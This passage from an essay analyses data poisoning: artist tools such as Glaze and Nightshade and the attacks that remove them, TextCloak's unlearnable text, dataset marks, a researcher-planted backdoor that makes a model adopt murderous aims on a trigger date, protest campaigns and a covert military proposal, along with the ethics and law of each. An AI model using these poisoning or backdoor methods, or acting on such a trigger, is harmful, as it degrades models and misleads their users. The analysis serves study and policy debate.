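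In most of the Nightshade tests, the researchers continued training a finished model on about 100,000 clean pictures. At a rate of 0.04%, only about 40 of those would show the poisoned concept, fewer than the hundred poisoned pictures. The whole dataset would have about 240,000 pictures of the concept, so it might take far more poisoned pictures to corrupt a model that a company trained on it from scratch. Nobody has published evidence that a commercial image generator learned a wrong concept from Nightshade, although Ben Zhao, who helped create it, told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded it.

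Nightshade's creators propose it as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests to leave pictures alone, and say they don't want to destroy AI models. Zhao argues that if unlicensed pictures become expensive to clean, companies may prefer to pay for licensed ones. If that is right, Nightshade could deter unlicensed scraping without ever damaging a model.

### Removing the protection

The Chicago group's surveys about Glaze reached 1,156 people in the art world, and 93% of artists rated the protection successful. When an artist had treated only a quarter of their online work, 87.2% still rated it successful.

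Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found much weaker protection. They treated works by ten artists with Glaze and two similar tools, then tried to imitate each artist from the treated works alone. Even switching to a different standard script for the extra training weakened Glaze considerably, although the script wasn't written to defeat it. When the team also cleaned the pictures with ordinary image software before training, people often couldn't tell the resulting imitations from those based on untreated art.

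That study used online workers as judges because most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that the workers resemble the customers an imitator might take from an artist, which is a fair response if the concern is artists' lost income.

Their more general objection would apply even to a much better tool. An artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture and can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, so an imitator can wait and try every cleaning method invented later. The Glaze team responded to the study by releasing version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods that Hönig and colleagues used but doesn't help with pictures that imitators had already saved.

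Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download these tools. They treated pictures of their own, which gave them before-and-after pairs, and trained a network to recognise the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the changes are more regular than the pictures underneath. Given a picture, the network reconstructs the change it thinks somebody made, $\hat\delta$. If the reconstruction contains enough information to suggest a real change, the software flags the picture and subtracts it:

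$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. At that rate, artists would have to post about 500,000 treated pictures of one concept for 100 to go undetected. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the aim was to prompt better protection, and that artists must know "they are still at risk". The LightShed team shares its code only with people who request it for research.

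Imitators may no longer need a special tool to remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction to remove noise. This defeated all six protections they tried and worked better than four specialised attacks, including LightShed. Newer and larger models were more effective. The team then tried to design protections that would survive this method, but failed.

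These results are worse for Glaze than for Nightshade. An imitator has perhaps 20 pictures to clean and can run a large model on each. A company with five billion pictures would need about 58 days on 1,000 processors, even if each picture took only a second. LightShed could reduce that time by first picking out the treated pictures. If the company then discards them, the artists get what they wanted, because the model won't learn from their work. They lose only if the company cleans the pictures and trains on them.

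### Data that teaches nothing

"Unlearnable" data is supposed to be useless for training while staying useful to people. Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed a recipe for pictures in 2021. In most poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the model's loss on some set of examples. Here the data's owner lowers it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\delta_i}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

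Suppose the owner adds the same faint pattern to every picture of a dog. A network can then label all of them correctly by looking for the pattern, so the loss falls close to zero before the network learns much about ears or legs. It then fails on ordinary pictures of dogs, which lack the pattern. The pattern is a shortcut like the yellow square on the stop signs, but it appears in all the examples instead of a few.

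Text is harder to treat this way because a language model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that lowering the loss didn't reliably make such a model worse. They returned to the two-level problem that Jagielski and colleagues had formulated for attackers, and chose the text that would do the most damage after training.

TextCloak uses a language model to rewrite the questions in a dataset, leaving the answers alone. It produces four versions of each batch, fine-tunes a copy of another model on each version, and tests the copies on clean questions. Reinforcement learning then rewards the rewriter for versions that made the copy worse, and penalises it for changing the meaning or writing unnaturally. These were the scores of one model, Qwen3-8B, on six kinds of question:

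| Questions | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary text | After treated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| Reading (RACE) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

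Training on the treated text lowered the average by 17.7 percentage points compared with ordinary text, while earlier methods lowered it by less than 3. The model kept most of its expected gain in mathematics, but in science and medicine it became far worse than it would have been without training. If the text were simply unlearnable, the last column would match the first. The harm in science and medicine makes the treated text an availability attack on whoever trains on it.

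Mixing in clean text didn't help much. When only 20% of the training data was treated science questions and the rest was clean questions from another dataset, the score was still 40.8%. Someone who had bought the clean dataset legitimately would lose much of its value too.

Some of the results also look fragile. Adding five random tokens to each example cut a larger model's score on the MMLU-Pro questions from 55.6% to 12.3%, a bigger drop than TextCloak caused. Another model, Phi-4, scored 11.2% on the reading questions before any fine-tuning, although guessing among four answers should score about 25%. The scores probably depend partly on whether a model replies in the expected format, so some of the damage may be easy to repair. Of the countermeasures the team tried, adversarial training recovered the most.

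### Marks that reveal who used the data

A data owner who wants evidence that a model was trained on its data can add a mark that changes the model just enough to be detected. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and puts it on its web pages. Later it measures the probability that a suspect model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on those pages, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The publisher has to keep the other 999 strings off the web, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

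Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise test for unlearning relied on the same idea. A scheme called SIREN marks pictures in a way that is meant to survive fine-tuning, so that their owner can trace the mark in an image generator trained on them.

A mark counts as poison under the definition used so far, since the owner adds it to change the trained model's behaviour. But the owner wants the smallest change that can still be measured, and the model's users would never notice it.

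Developers can remove marks, sometimes by accident. Filters for duplicates might discard a string that appears on every page, and SIREN was one of the six schemes that Pleimling and colleagues defeated with ordinary image models. A mark that survives proves only that a developer used the data, so the owner would still have to show that the developer had no right to use it.

### Researchers who poison their own models

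Most of what we know about backdoors in language models comes from researchers who planted them, as in the experiments with 250 documents and with the agent that had the download command. Schneier (2026) quotes a newer example in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. Researchers trained a model on the good aims of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When they gave the model a date that matched the first film, it adopted the murderous aims of that film's robot, although no training example had shown it doing so. The researchers concluded that it might be difficult to prevent such backdoors by filtering out suspicious data.

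Nobody could have learned this from the few known attacks. The researchers owned the model or had the right to train it, and they published what they did. The same work, with no change to the training, would become an attack if they put the model on a public repository under a misleading name, as the PoisonGPT demonstration did.

### Poisoning as protest

In 2021, Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues at Northwestern University suggested that the public could use its data as a bargaining chip against technology companies. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes two of their methods. One was a data strike, in which people delete or withhold their data. The other was data poisoning, for example with AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement it meets so that Google can't tell what the user likes. (Advertisers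 who pay for each click may not enjoy being part of the protest.)

Supporters now apply the same reasoning to AI. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) compares data poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. Schoettner's *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026) quotes a related argument that people who corrupt data to protect their privacy are often responding to earlier misuse of data.

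Poisoning resembles sabotage more than it resembles Parks's protest. Civil disobedience, as the philosopher John Rawls defined it, is public, and those who practise it accept the legal consequences. Parks broke the rule openly, and the police arrested her. A poisoner usually needs the developer not to notice. Putting salt in a hotel's sugar bowl is a closer comparison, and it has the same weakness, because it affects the hotel's guests just as poisoning can affect a model's users.

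In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning is effective enough to count as resistance. Tools like Glaze protect only artists who know about and use them, and developers adapt. He argues that protest would seriously threaten AI companies only if it made their systems useless for at least some important purposes.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, has roughly that aim. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", because its members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that such systems threaten humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project supplies an almost endless stream of faulty computer code, and website owners hide links to it where crawlers will find them. A member told The Register that the people behind the project worked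 for major American AI companies, and called it a weapon. The project's members don't think regulation can stop a technology that is already available worldwide.

If advanced AI could destroy humanity, damaging it may look like self-defence on everyone's behalf. That is the strongest case for the project, but it holds only if the damage makes AI less dangerous. Faulty code is more likely to teach a coding assistant to write faulty programs, which other people will then install. A model that writes insecure software for hospitals isn't obviously safer than one that writes good software. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage.

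There is no evidence so far that Poison Fountain has changed any model, although Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that faulty code can get past the usual filters.

### Planting falsehoods for chatbots

Other protesters want chatbots to give embarrassing answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that had attracted 46,000 followers since January. In June its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For some time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary stating that Trump was dead.

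The search summary retrieved the story from the web, which requires no training, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. A journalist had earlier published an article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes this story as an example of poisoned training data, but it was also retrieval, because a day is far too short for a company to retrain its main model and release it.

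Members of the group can say they exposed a real weakness with a joke that no attentive person would believe. Reddit told AdNews that the group was clearly satire, and took no action for that reason. But the joke was clear only in the original post. DuckDuckGo's users, who had done nothing to provoke the group, saw a single sentence with a date and a cause of death.

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that brands do much the same thing when they try to influence what AI systems recommend, and that what one person calls poisoning another might call "a brand campaign". The comparison doesn't excuse the group, but it is hard to condemn the group without also criticizing the brands.

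### A proposal for covert military poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI before any war begins, so that their drones might fail to recognise American vehicles. The views are his own.

Conti bases the legal case on Title 50 of the United States Code, which deals with covert action. The president must formally approve such an operation and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead it, with technical help from the Department of Defense. He thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer who works for the adversary. He also discusses slow distortions that escape notice and backdoors that stay inactive until certain conditions arise.

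Conti also proposes following the law of armed conflict, although he accepts that it doesn't bind such operations in peacetime. Planners would poison only military systems, make sure that doing so offered a concrete military advantage, and limit triggers to clearly defined military situations to avoid harming civilians. He corrects his own side's claim that poison will "ensure misidentification", noting that nobody can promise this because poison could only make mistakes more likely.

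Poisoning the training data of an enemy's targeting system is arguably defensive. It may save soldiers' lives without killing anyone, and armies have long used camouflage and decoys for the same purpose. A country whose forces would be the target has a better claim to be defending itself than someone who poisons a company's model because they dislike the company.

Conti himself names several of the risks. Adversaries could poison American AI systems too, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Adversaries might also keep using a damaged system and blame the United States when it killed civilians. Poisoning could weaken trust in AI everywhere.

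Two of his aims also conflict, because an operation to make an enemy misidentify vehicles for years has to stay secret, but the enemy has to suspect the truth before it will lose confidence in its AI. Keeping the harm to military targets may also be harder than he suggests. A detector that learns to mistake armoured vehicles for lorries may also start mistaking lorries for armoured vehicles. A narrow trigger would reduce that danger, but Hu and colleagues' results varied so much between training runs that no planner could be sure it would work without testing the enemy's own model.

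### The same questions for every case

The table applies the same questions to each case, with the Gmail spammers included as a plain attack.

| Case | Whose data? | Who authorised the change? | Did the developer take it without permission? | How far does the effect spread? | Does anyone give notice? | Who else might suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | The artist's | The artist | Usually | Imitations of that artist | The tool is public, treated pictures are usually unlabelled | Hardly anyone |
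| Nightshade | The artist's | The artist | Often | One concept and its relatives | The tool is public, and its makers told AI companies before publishing | The model's users |
| TextCloak | The owner's | The owner | Assumed | A whole kind of task | Not required | Users, and owners of other data in the mix |
| Dataset marks | The owner's | The owner | The owner wants to find out | Barely measurable | Not until the test | Hardly anyone |
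| Research models | The researchers' | The researchers | No | The test model | Yes, in the paper | Nobody, if the model stays private |
| Poison Fountain | Site owners' pages | Site owners | Often | Any model that learns the code | The campaign is public, the links are hidden | Programmers and their customers |
| Reddit group | Members' posts | Members | Depends on Reddit's agreements | Anyone who asks a chatbot | Obvious to readers of the post | The public and people named |
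| Conti's proposal | The adversary's | The US president | No | A military system, possibly others | None | Civilians near the fighting |
| Gmail spammers | Reports in Gmail | Nobody at Google | No | Other Gmail users | None | Other Gmail users |

Owning the data isn't enough to make poisoning defensive. The attacker in Severi and Meyer's experiments submits harmless programs that might well be the attacker's own, and the Pravda network publishes on its own sites. A developer having taken data without asking isn't enough either, because the people who later use the model usually had no part in that.

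A better test is whether the developer could have avoided the harm by respecting the owner's wishes. A company that doesn't use an artist's pictures won't be harmed by Glaze or Nightshade. Gmail had no such way to avoid the spammers' attacks, and neither did the target of Conti's operation. Poison Fountain could be defensive or not, depending on how a site owner uses it. An owner who forbids crawlers and serves bad code to those that come anyway is acting much like the artist, but one who invites crawlers in order to feed them bad code is deceiving developers who respected the owner's stated wishes.

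A clear, machine-readable notice that pictures are off limits is important because many developers get pictures from public lists such as LAION and may never see what the artist wrote on the original page. The notice lets honest developers leave the pictures out, and it doesn't have to reveal which ones are poisoned.

On this test, dataset marks and Glaze are the easiest to defend, partly because they harm few other people. Nightshade is defensible when the artist has given notice, but less so the further its effects spread beyond the artist's own subjects. Poison Fountain, the false news of Trump's death and Conti's plan are attacks. One of them may still be justified, but its supporters would have to show that the goal is important enough to warrant an attack and that the attack would advance it.

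### The law

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, quoted by Schoettner, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take technical measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. The article doesn't make poisoning a crime, and it makes no exception for artists, so a provider would have to guard against Nightshade just as it would against a criminal's attack.

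The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally cause damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. That term covers nearly every machine on the internet. The Act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and a model that has learned false things could fit that description. But an artist who posts a picture doesn't send it to a training computer. The developer's crawler fetches it, and the developer then chooses to train on it. An artist who only wanted to keep companies away could also deny intending any damage. That denial would be much harder for Poison Fountain because of its published statement.

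Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks broader. Section 3 covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if they intend to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. Much would depend on whether a developer who collects a page has consented to whatever is on it. In 2006 the High Court ruled on a similar question in the case of David Lennon, who had sent about five million emails to a former employer. It held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to a flood of it meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that developers don't consent to poisoned pages either, although Lennon sent his emails to the company, while a crawler collects pages that nobody sent it.

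Freiberger notes in *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* that these laws could in theory apply to poisoning. German law has a separate offence of unlawfully altering data, which Schoettner also lists. That offence would fit an intruder who edits a company's training set better than it would fit an artist who edits their own drawings.

By contrast, the operation Conti proposes wouldn't break the American Act if it were properly approved, because the Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by US intelligence agencies. That exemption doesn't apply in the country whose data the agency corrupts, where the recruited engineer could be prosecuted for espionage or worse.

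*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines prompt injection under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its conclusions wouldn't automatically apply to poisoning, because someone who injects a prompt acts on a system in use, while a poisoner may never touch that system.

No court in the United States or Britain appears to have decided whether publishing poisoned data on one's own website is an unauthorised act against the developer who collects it, whether a less accurate model counts as a damaged computer, or whether the poisoner has a stronger defence if the developer copied the work without permission. Claims by third parties also appear to be untested. If a model trained on poisoned code wrote a program that failed and injured someone, a court would have to divide the blame among the person who planted the code, the developer who trained on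 it and the company that installed the program.
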